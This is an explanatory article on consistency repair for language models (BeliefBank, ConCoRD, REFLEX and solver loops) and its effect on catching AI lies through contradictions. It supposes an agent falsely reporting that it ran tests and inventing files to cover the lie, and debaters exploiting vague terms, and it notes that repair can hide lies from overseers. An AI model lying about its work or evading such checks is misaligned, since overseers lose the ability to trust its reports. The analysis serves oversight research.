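# Making language models' answers consistent, and what this does to lie detection

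## How contradictions can expose a lie, and how honest errors hide it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pre-training), then adjust it with smaller sets of examples or with rewards for good answers (fine-tuning). The finished model answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks for people.

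Language models contradict themselves. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. The model next answered that the gas plants produce is oxygen, and then that the gas plants produce is green. Nothing in the exchange suggests an attempt to mislead.

A contradiction is one of the few signs of a lie that people supervising an AI system can see without already knowing the truth. In consistency-based lie detection, an overseer asks a model related questions and treats contradictions among its answers as evidence of a lie. Honest mistakes also produce contradictions, which makes lies harder to detect. Researchers have ways to remove many of these mistakes. Some pass the model's answers through a constraint solver, a program that looks for the set of true and false labels that best fits a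 list of rules. Others fine-tune the model so that its answers agree with one another. Whether this helps someone looking for lies depends on how it changes both the rate of contradiction when the model answers honestly and the rate when it lies.

### Beliefs, honest errors and lies

Here, a model believes a statement if it answers questions as though the statement were true. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. A model believes that eagles are birds if it says yes to "Are eagles birds?" and to rewordings of the question, and if its answers about feathers and eggs are consistent with that. Kassner and colleagues record each belief as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a strength between 0 and 1, so "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9 is a fairly strong belief.

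A model lies when it makes a statement that its other behaviour shows it takes to be false. An honest error is a false or contradictory answer without any such conflict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly argue that a detector of falsehoods should look for cases where the model believes X and says not-X, and ignore cases where it is simply mistaken. It is an honest error if a model describes an event wrongly because its training data stops before the event happened. But the model is lying if it gives the right answer in every neutral setting and the wrong one only where the right answer would reveal a broken rule.

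This definition is broader than strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues describe as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. It is also hard to apply, because a model's beliefs can change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen, Gemini kept to this under questioning and was hard to talk out of it. They read the result as a change of belief. By contrast, when the prompts came from MASK, a test of honesty built on invented scenarios, the model almost always went back to calling itself Gemini after being told it could stop role-playing. An overseer who compares a model's answers in two settings could therefore mistake a changed belief for a lie.

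### Counting broken constraints

A constraint is a rule that links the truth of statements, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings". It takes at least two answers to break one, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is why contradictions survive training. Standard fine-tuning scores each answer on its own, either by the probability that the model gives to a target answer or by a reward for the answer it wrote, so the score doesn't fall when two answers contradict each other. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that shifts its answer towards whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each reply can look sensible, and the fault shows only when someone compares replies to different users.

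The violation rate turns this into a number:

violation rate = broken constraints / applicable constraints

A constraint applies when the model's answers affirm its condition, and it breaks when they also deny its conclusion. Suppose a model answers that a robin is a bird, has wings and has a backbone, and that it does not lay eggs, is not a fish and has no gills.

| Constraint | Does it apply? | Result |
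|---|---|---|
| If a robin is a bird, it has wings | Yes | Kept |
| If a robin is a bird, it has a backbone | Yes | Kept |
| If a robin is a bird, it is not a fish | Yes | Kept |
| If a robin is a bird, it lays eggs | Yes | Broken |
| If a robin is a fish, it has gills | No | Not counted |

Four constraints apply and one breaks, so the violation rate is 1/4, or 0.25.

Leaving out the constraints that do not apply makes a difference, because an "if A, then B" rule fails only when A is true and B is false. That is one of four possible combinations, so a model that answered by tossing a coin would satisfy three quarters of such rules. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how far a model gets from chance towards perfect satisfaction. Counting only applicable constraints has a similar effect, since the coin-tossing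 model then breaks half of them and scores 0.5, where 0 is perfect. Macaw, the question-answering model that Kassner and colleagues tested in 2021, broke about 27% of the applicable constraints in a set of simple facts about animals and plants.

### Why an isolated lie should clash with the truth

Asking about related facts can expose a lie. For example, a coding agent might report that it ran a full set of software tests when it ran none. If it had run them, a results file would exist, the machine's log would show some minutes of activity, and particular tests would have passed or failed. An overseer can ask the agent about each of these. If the agent lies only about the original claim and answers everything else truthfully, its true answers will contradict the lie.

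The agent could cover its lie by changing the neighbouring answers too, for example by inventing a results file. But that file would need a size, a date and contents, and each new falsehood adds more constraints. An honest model doesn't have to do this, because true statements about the same world can't contradict one another. This difference is why contradictions can be treated as evidence of lying.

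Questioning exposes some lies less easily than others. A false report about a test run involves files, times and outputs that an overseer can ask about, but a false answer to "did you consider taking a shortcut?" leaves almost nothing to follow up on. A model may also keep extending its story until the overseer runs out of questions. Smith and colleagues note that questioning is often enough to establish what a model believes, provided the answers stay the same across rewordings, but that it may fail when the model is sustaining a lie. The overseer must then infer the belief from how the model behaves in other settings. Experiments are needed to find out how well real models keep up a lie under questioning.

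AI debate, a proposed method for training and supervising very capable systems, uses the same asymmetry. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides between them, and the developer rewards them accordingly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) envisages fine-tuning a pre-trained model in this way, under rules that make honesty the best strategy. A dishonest debater can try to escape through a vague term. For example, it might falsely claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", and count the number 5 in whichever range its opponent challenges. Cross-examination prevents this because the opponent can question separate copies of the debater that cannot communicate, and show the judge any mismatch. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes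 a related protocol in which a saved copy of a debater answers each query and then returns to its saved state, so that no answer can depend on an earlier one. Buhl and colleagues note that, in theory, with perfect play and unlimited computing power on both sides, debate with cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them by splitting an easy question into subclaims too hard for the other to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this strategy. Cross-examination also assumes that copies of an honest debater will agree. Two honest copies could differ on a sufficiently obscure question, and the judge would then rule against the honest side.

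### The noise floor of current models

A model's noise floor is its violation rate when it is answering honestly. If the floor were zero, a single contradiction would prove a lie. Current models contradict themselves much less than earlier ones did, but their floor is still above zero.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) offers recent evidence on how reliably good models answer well. The study gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four that test the same skill, with a seed and three variants that change the names, word order or layout. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly. The study also estimated how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, which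 takes sixteen correct answers. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%.

These figures measure reliability, which is related to the violation rate but not identical to it. If the constraints are true, two correct answers can never break one, so every contradiction contains at least one wrong answer. But a model that gives the same wrong answer six times has not contradicted itself, and across the 18 models about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six recorded runs. Variants within a family may also have different correct answers, with no logical rule connecting them. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, so the missing 14% is not a noise floor for everyday questions. The compounding does carry over to lie detection,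 because a small error rate per answer becomes a large one when a test needs many answers to be consistent.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) comes closer to counting logical violations. In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested models that have since been superseded on 350 questions, each with four rewrites. Some rewrites changed only the grammar. Others changed the logical form, for instance by adding a double negation or replacing "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of cases. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 60.3%, and o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, in 96.9%. A model fails a question if any of its five answers is wrong, so the failure rates implied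 by these figures overstate how often it violates a single constraint. For individual types of rewrite, GPT-5.4 failed on between 0 and about 8% of pairs of original and rewritten questions, with double negation near the top of that range and grammatical rewording near the bottom.

An honest error can look like evasion, as one of Gu and Chen's results shows. When they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". All 119 answers were wrong, and the share of fully correct families in that category fell from 92% to 20%. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution, but an overseer would have seen the model affirm a claim and then refuse to commit to the same claim in other words.

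Newer models do better on some tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for probabilities that should be consistent with each other. Suppose a news source may be careful or careless. The probability that its report is true should equal the average of the probability if the source is careful and the probability if it is careless, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible cases add up to one. The gaps appeared when a model had to infer a hidden fact from records and then reason from it.

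Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, which separates two kinds of noise that would affect a lie detector differently. The models GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps scattered around zero as the wording changed, so an overseer could shrink them by repeating the question and averaging the answers. Gemini's gaps settled around values away from zero and remained when the question was asked again, so they would look like signs of lying every time. In every model, larger gaps went with answers further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of that link is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the true value. The experiment involved no lying, so the contradictions in it pointed to plain mistakes.

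The floor of inconsistency also depends on how the overseer reads the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the average departure from one was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability off the first fragment of text the model would produce, and 0.122 when the model stated a probability in words. For a specialised model, it was 0.064. Larger models don't reliably have a lower floor. Richardson and colleagues found that pre-trained models failed systematically on negation and on statements that exclude each other, and that larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones did.

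### What noise costs a lie detector

An overseer can still detect lies despite a noise floor, but has to ask more questions. A short calculation shows how many more.

Let e₀ be a model's violation rate when it answers honestly and e₁ its rate when it lies. The detection gap is D = e₁ − e₀. The overseer tests n applicable constraints and raises an alarm if the share violated is above the midpoint between e₀ and e₁.

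An honest model sets off a false alarm when its observed share exceeds its true rate by at least D/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes strays that far: the chance is at most exp(−2n(D/2)²), which simplifies to exp(−nD²/2). The same limit applies to a lying model that slips under the midpoint. Setting the limit equal to an acceptable error rate d and solving for n gives

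n = 2 ln(1/d) / D²

The gap enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the number of checks.

The table shows this calculation for d = 0.01, which allows at most one false alarm in a hundred honest cases and at most one miss in a hundred lies. The honest rates, 0.165 before repair and 0.08 after, come from experiments with ConCoRD, a system that repairs contradictory answers. The lying rates are assumptions. A rate of 0.30 would mean that lying breaks about one in six of the constraints that honest errors leave intact.

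| Case | Honest rate e₀ | Lying rate e₁ (assumed) | Gap D | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.165 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 506 |
| Repair removes honest errors only | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 191 |
| Both rates fall by about half | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 2,180 |
| Lies become nearly as consistent as honest answers | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 23,026 |

Removing only the honest errors cuts the number of checks the overseer needs by more than half. If the same repair also lowers the contradiction rate for dishonest answers to 0.10, the overseer needs about 45 times as many checks as with no repair, even though the model contradicts itself less in both conditions. The third row may be the most instructive, because there the repair has no special effect on lies. It removes the same proportion of contradictions from honest and dishonest answers, which shrinks the gap between the two rates by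 that proportion, so the overseer needs more checks. With an honest rate of 0.08, the dishonest rate has to stay above 0.215 for the repair to help.

Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative counts because it assumes only that the outcomes are independent and have a known range. A normal approximation, with the threshold set to balance the two kinds of error, gives about 205, 60, 500 and 4,400 checks for the four rows, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

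Measured lying rates would be better than assumed ones, but they are hard to get. Estimating e₁ requires examples known to be lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have examples of strategic deception that it can label with confidence. The honest rate varies with the subject. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 got every version right in all of Gu and Chen's families on multi-step inference, but in only half of those on nested negation. An overseer who set the threshold from an average and then asked a run of questions full of negations would accuse an honest model, so the baseline has to come from the same kinds of question.

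The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, but checks on a single lie share a topic, and a model that is confused about the topic will fail many of them together. Kelly and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between failures within families of similar prompts for the twelve best models. If violations on one topic were correlated to that degree, 506 checks would carry about as much information as 5 to 11 independent ones, and further questions would add almost none. Spreading the checks over many topics restores independence, which suits an overseer who wants to know whether a model lies habitually. But it helps little if the overseer suspects a single false statement. If only a tenth of the checks touch the lie, the gap shrinks to a tenth and the number of checks needed grows a hundredfold, from 506 to more than 50,000.

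When lies are rare, even a detector that meets its target can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one statement in a thousand is a lie and the overseer tests every statement at d = 0.01. Among a thousand statements, the detector will probably catch the lie but also raise about ten false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven is real. To make half of the alarms real, the overseer has to lower d to 0.001. Without repair, that takes 759 independent checks per statement.

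## Storing answers and repairing them with a constraint solver

One way to lower a model's noise floor is to correct its answers afterwards, without changing the model. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, keeps a permanent record of a model's answers, checks it for contradictions and changes the answers that fit worst with the rest. A raw answer is the model's original answer, and a repaired answer is what the solver changed it to.

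### How BeliefBank decides which answers to change

BeliefBank stores each yes-or-no answer as a belief, with the model's confidence as its strength. The constraints come from outside the model. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They turned the facts about these concepts into rules, so that "a dog has a tail" became "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and removed the false ones by hand. They also assumed that neighbouring categories exclude each other, so that nothing can be both a dog and a bird. Each exclusion takes two rules, one in each direction, so the 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions make 2,612 rules in total.

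The researchers then added weaker rules that run backwards, from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail. These discourage the solver from taking the easy option of resolving a clash by marking the general statements false. Denying that a poodle is a dog now incurs a penalty if the poodle still has a tail.

Every rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. Changing a stored answer also carries a penalty, in proportion to the strength of the belief. The system looks for the labels with the lowest total:

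total penalty = λ × (strengths of the changed answers) + (weights of the broken constraints)

This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. The scaling factor λ (lambda) sets how much weight the model's own answers get relative to the rules. The solver keeps every answer, even contradictory ones, if λ is very large, and will overturn any number of confident answers to satisfy one rule if λ is close to zero.

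One of Macaw's mistakes shows how this works. The model said that a pine is a plant, which is right, and also that it is a vertebrate. Suppose it holds "plant" with strength 0.7, "vertebrate" with 0.8 and "tree" with 0.9. The two rules that stop anything from being both a plant and a vertebrate weigh 1.0 each, and "if X is a tree, X is a plant" weighs 0.8. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

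| Possible repair | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pine is not a vertebrate | 0.8λ | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Pine is not a plant | 0.7λ | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.6λ | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

With λ at 1, the solver drops "vertebrate", even though the model assigned it higher confidence than "plant", because "tree" supports "plant". With λ at 3, the solver leaves the contradiction in place because that has the lowest penalty.

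Real cases involve far more statements, and just 30 statements allow more than a billion combinations of true and false. BeliefBank therefore rewrites each rule "if A, then B" as "B, or not A" and passes the problem to Z3, a general-purpose solver that can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Kassner and colleagues chose the rule weights by trying different values on 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants and keeping the values that gave the most accurate repaired answers. They also tuned λ in advance, on data they kept out of the main test.

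### Reminding the model of its earlier answers

BeliefBank's other mechanism picks three stored answers about the animal or plant in a new question and puts them at the start of the prompt. Macaw, for example, answered that swallows have gills, but answered that they don't when the prompt began with its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

Kassner and colleagues compared two ways of picking the three answers. One picks at random from the stored answers about the same entity. The other uses the constraints to find the stored answers that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no". If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, answering "no" would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both go into the prompt.

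The model supplied the reminders itself, so it isn't obvious why they should help. Kassner and colleagues suggest that a reminder may steer the model toward a relevant fact or resolve an ambiguity. For example, "A swallow has wings" makes it clear that the question is about the bird.

### The test on animals and plants

Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants, each labelled true or false. People labelled some of the sentences about each animal or plant, and the rules supplied the remaining labels. Macaw received the questions in ten batches. Most of the sentences are false, so a model could get a high percentage right by always saying no. For this reason, the researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct with the share of true sentences that it recognises. Consistency is one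 minus the violation rate. The table gives both scores after the last batch.

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Reminders picked at random from the topic | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Most relevant reminders | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Constraint solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Solver and most relevant reminders | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The solver cut the violation rate from 27.5% to 4% and made the answers more accurate. Accuracy could improve because Macaw's mistakes were mostly false statements that it called true. It recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it called true were true. A wrong yes to a statement such as "a pine is a vertebrate" clashes with several correct answers, so the smallest repair is usually to remove it.

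Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test was made, though. The rules that the solver enforces also produced many of the labels, so answers that obey the rules tend to match the labels. The solver also needed many related answers before it helped much. After the first batch, it had raised F1 only from 69.2% to 72.3%, and most of the improvement came later, as the store of answers grew.

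Randomly chosen reminders raised accuracy, measured by F1, by more than eight points but did not change consistency. When the researchers asked every question again with Macaw's raw answers to all the others available as reminders, F1 reached only 74.5%. F1 was higher when they built up the record in batches, because later prompts could draw on answers that were already more accurate.

The solver sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules connect such facts with cats. Together they outweighed the strong rule supporting the correct answer, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Kassner and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the number of constraints and their weights, even after tuning. An overseer who saw only the repaired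 answers would see no contradiction.

Reminders can spread an error in a similar way. Macaw had wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, and when a later prompt included this answer, the model withdrew its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. Correcting errors early therefore improves later answers too. In a brief trial, a person fixed all the wrong answers in the record after the first batch, about six on average. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two percentage points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

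### Letting the model write its own reasons

BeliefBank works only on subjects for which somebody has collected rules. ConCoRD, a system from 2022, uses an NLI model to estimate them instead. Two other systems prompt the language model for reasons and build the constraints from those.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3, which accepted both "one is a number that comes before zero" and "one is a number that comes after zero". The method prompts the model to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. For "war cannot have a tie", GPT-3's explanation for "true" was that a war always has a victor and a loser. The method then repeats this step on each explanation, which produces a tree. A branch stops growing when GPT-3 gives opposite answers to an explanation and its negation, as a consistent model should. The system discards branches that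 never reach this point. In the main experiments, a tree had at most 18 explanations.

The explanations at the ends of the branches serve as the beliefs. For an explanation E that the model accepts, the strength is

w = (p(E) − p(not E)) / (p(E) + p(not E))

where p is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the answer "true". If it gives 0.9 to the explanation and 0.1 to its negation, the strength is 0.8. If it gives 0.9 to both, the strength is zero, because the model's yes carries no information. The constraints can come from the tree itself, since a reason for a statement should imply that statement. The version that worked best used a small NLI model to compare every pair of statements in the tree. A MaxSAT solver called RC2 then labels all of them, including the original question.

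Jung and colleagues found that, compared with asking GPT-3 directly, maieutic prompting raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 72.5% on Com2Sense, a test of common sense. On CREAK, which checks claims about people, places and things, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. Sampling 20 lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote reached 61.4% and 70.5% on the two tests. Accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6% when the constraints relied on GPT-3's own probabilities instead of the NLI model, so about half of the improvement there depended on that model.

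Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built a larger graph with a system called REFLEX. It turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement, asks the model for premises that would imply it, and then asks for premises that would imply those. Because a model can produce a reason that it would reject if asked directly, REFLEX also asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion, and records a confidence for both. Maieutic prompting doesn't ask the model to check the implications in this way.

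REFLEX adds the negation of each statement, with a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true, and requires at least one of the answer options to be true. The graph for a question has more than 350 nodes on average. The RC2 solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. Rules are weighted too, so the solver can reject a bad rule and leave the statements unchanged. In one example, the model's answers were that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders. The solver used the surrounding beliefs to reverse the answer about spiders.

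On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised the consistency of Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters, to about 96%, from between 85.7% and 88.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third. REFLEX also let the system explain each answer with a chain of statements that it had actually used to reach it.

Accuracy probably stayed flat because REFLEX's beliefs and rules both came from the same model, whereas people had checked BeliefBank's rules. In REFLEX, a confident false belief can overrule a correct one. For example, Entailer assigned high confidence to the false statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the statement that deltas are reservoirs that always provide fresh water, but the solver reversed this answer.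 When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct. Another 30% or so involved a missing rule. For instance, the system concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because its graph did not include the fact that people have two.

### Solvers and newer models

Macaw, Entailer and this version of GPT-3 are long out of date, so we can infer little from their scores about how often today's models contradict themselves. The method has also changed. In much of the recent work, the solver finds the conflicting answers and the model revises them itself.

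*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested this on 390 "case files". Each contains premises, such as the rules for booking rooms, and several related questions. The model answers that a claim follows from the premises, contradicts them or is unknown, then translates its answer into a logical formula. A solver checks whether the premises and all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, it returns a small group of answers that is enough to produce the conflict. The model is given this group and proposes a change, which is kept only if the solver finds the result consistent. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

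In one case, a model answered that two meetings could overlap and later answered that every overlap respected the room's capacity. Under the premises, these answers could not both be true, and the repair changed the first answer to "unknown".

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, gave answers that could all be true together in 56% of the question sets without the solver and 94% with it. Across five open-weight models, the solver raised this share from 46–56% to 88–94%. A single contradiction makes a whole set count as inconsistent, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the violation rates for Macaw. The solver also raised accuracy by four or five points. Asking the models to reason step by step instead gave almost the same accuracy but far less consistency (60% of sets for DeepSeek-R1).

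A system could become perfectly consistent by answering "unknown", which can't contradict any other answer. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of such answers stayed between 16% and 19%. The translation into logic is a weaker point, since a manual check of 100 cases found eight wrong translations.

A model repairs its answers better if the feedback includes a concrete example of what went wrong. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests this on 65 safety questions about the actions a machine must take. Feedback that listed the broken requirements and gave a specific situation in which the answer failed did 18.5 percentage points better than the list alone. *VeriCoT* (2025) applies a similar loop to the steps of a model's reasoning, translating each step into logic and returning the errors to the model. With this feedback, the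 share of answers that were both correct and verified rose by 9.5 points on average.

Open-ended text is hard to translate into logic, so *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a language model to judge consistency instead. Its system, QXR, uses the model to check whether a group of claims can all be true. If they can't, QXR splits the group in half to find the smallest set that still conflicts. When neither half conflicts on its own, the conflict must involve claims from both, so QXR holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other. It then deletes as few claims as it can to break every conflict it has found.

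Checking stored answers together can catch contradictions that checking them in pairs would miss. Any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't. Checking every pair of 30 claims would take 435 calls to the judge and still miss this kind of conflict.

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of around 30 claims from fact-checking data, so the contradictions were between outside sources, not between a model's own answers. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked to pick out a consistent set in one go, and 97% with QXR. On another, it did slightly better without QXR. He and colleagues warn that consistent claims can still be false, and that automatic deletion can suppress a correct minority view.

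Companies can already buy checks of this kind. In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the general release of a service that tests a model's answers against a customer's own rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns its findings, and the customer decides whether to use the answer, have it rewritten or ask the user to clarify. The raw answer stays available to anyone who wants to know why it failed, which matters if the failure was a deliberate falsehood.

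The memory of AI agents resembles BeliefBank's permanent record. Agents store information over many sessions and have to notice when it goes out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a new observation undermines an old memory without directly contradicting it, and the best model scored 55.2%. *PACMI* (2026) borrows from truth maintenance systems, a 1970s technique that records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when a reason fails. Storing beliefs with strengths doesn't always help, however. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), replacing old information with new did just as well on a common memory test, which contains few contradictions from unreliable sources. Weighing the evidence helped on a test with more contradictions, once the system had an estimate of how reliable each observation was.

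## ConCoRD: estimating the constraints between answers

BeliefBank can repair answers about animals and plants because people collected rules about them in advance. Most subjects have no such collection of rules, including the log files and test results that an overseer might ask a coding agent about. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) estimate the constraints between answers instead. Their system, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to judge whether one answer entails or contradicts another. A solver then picks the combination of answers that fits best.

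In one example from the ConCoRD paper, Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" An NLI model can detect the inconsistency by comparing only the first and last answers. It learned during training that birds have feet, so it is likely to judge that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feet". This knowledge replaces BeliefBank's handwritten rule, but the NLI model's mistakes also become constraints.

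### Candidate answers, relations and factors

ConCoRD starts with the base model, whose answers need repair. For each question in a batch, the base model proposes one or more candidate answers, each with a probability p. A converter then combines each question and candidate answer into a statement, so that "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Tbilisi" become "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia". These statements are closer than the question-answer pairs to the sentences that NLI models were trained on.

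For each pair of statements, the NLI model picks the most likely relation and gives it a probability r. The first statement may entail the second, contradict it or have no bearing on it. Two statements that entail each other count as equivalent. Mitchell and colleagues used existing models for both jobs without retraining either.

The solver then marks each candidate true or false. Every combination of marks has a score, which is the product of these factors:

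| Source of the factor | Value |
|---|---|
| A candidate with probability p | p / (1 − p) if marked true, 1 if marked false |
| A relation with probability r | 1 if the marks respect it, 1 − r if they break it |
| The rule of one answer per question | 1 if exactly one candidate is true, 0 otherwise |

The first factor is the odds of the answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1, or 9. The last factor is zero for any combination with two answers to one question, which makes the whole product zero and rules that combination out. A factor graph is a diagram that shows which factors in such a product depend on which candidates.

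Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the highest score becomes a weighted MaxSAT problem like BeliefBank's, but with different penalties for changing an answer. In BeliefBank, the penalty is proportional to the answer's strength, so it is only a tenth larger for a belief of strength 0.99 than for one of 0.9. In ConCoRD, the penalty for changing a yes to a no is the logarithm of the odds of yes, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99.

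### Why the capital of Afghanistan changes to Kabul

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with two questions, about the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. The base model's most likely answer to both is Tbilisi. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Batumi 0.1 for Georgia. Suppose also that the NLI model gives a probability of 0.9 that "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" contradicts "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia". (All of these numbers are invented, and so is the choice of Batumi, another Georgian city, as the second candidate.)

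| Afghanistan | Georgia | Answer factors | Relation factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.22 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 1 | 7.36 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.82 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |

Without the relation, the first row would have the highest score, 11. The contradiction reduces that score to 1.1. Changing either answer would remove the contradiction. Replacing Tbilisi with Batumi divides the answer factors by 81, but replacing Tbilisi with Kabul in the answer about Afghanistan divides them by only about 1.5, so the solver makes the second change.

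The repair is correct here because the base model was more confident in the true answer. If the confidences were reversed, with 0.9 for Tbilisi in Afghanistan and 0.55 for Tbilisi in Georgia, the solver would keep the false answer and make Batumi the capital of Georgia. The repaired answers would still be free of contradictions.

### Balancing the two models

The base model and the NLI model may not be equally reliable, so ConCoRD has a setting β, between 0 and 1, that divides the weight between them. ConCoRD raises each answer factor to the power β and each relation factor to the power 1 − β. With β at 1, the solver returns the base model's raw answers, and with β at 0 it uses only the relations. In the invented example, the solver chooses Kabul if β is below about 0.85.

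ConCoRD has a second setting, the threshold λ (lambda), and discards any relation with a probability below it. This λ differs from BeliefBank's, which scales the penalty for changing answers. With λ above 0.9, ConCoRD would drop the contradiction between the two capitals from the graph, and Tbilisi would remain the answer to both questions.

Entailments need a further adjustment. Suppose "a robin is a bird" entails ten other statements, each entailment has a probability of 0.9, and the base model has nine of the ten statements right and one wrong. If the solver marks "a robin is a bird" true, it breaks one relation, and the relation factors multiply to 0.1. If it marks the statement false, it breaks none, because "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, and the product is 1. The relation factors therefore favour the wrong mark by ten to one, even though nine of the ten entailed statements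 support the right one.

Mitchell and colleagues' entailment correction gives the full factor of 1 only when both statements are true. A broken entailment still gets 1 − r, and one that holds only because its first statement is false gets the square root of 1 − r. In the robin example, the product for "false" falls to 0.00001 while the product for "true" stays at 0.1. Leaving aside the base model's confidence, the correction amounts to a majority vote when all the relations are equally probable. The solver keeps the general statement unless more than half of the statements it entails are false.

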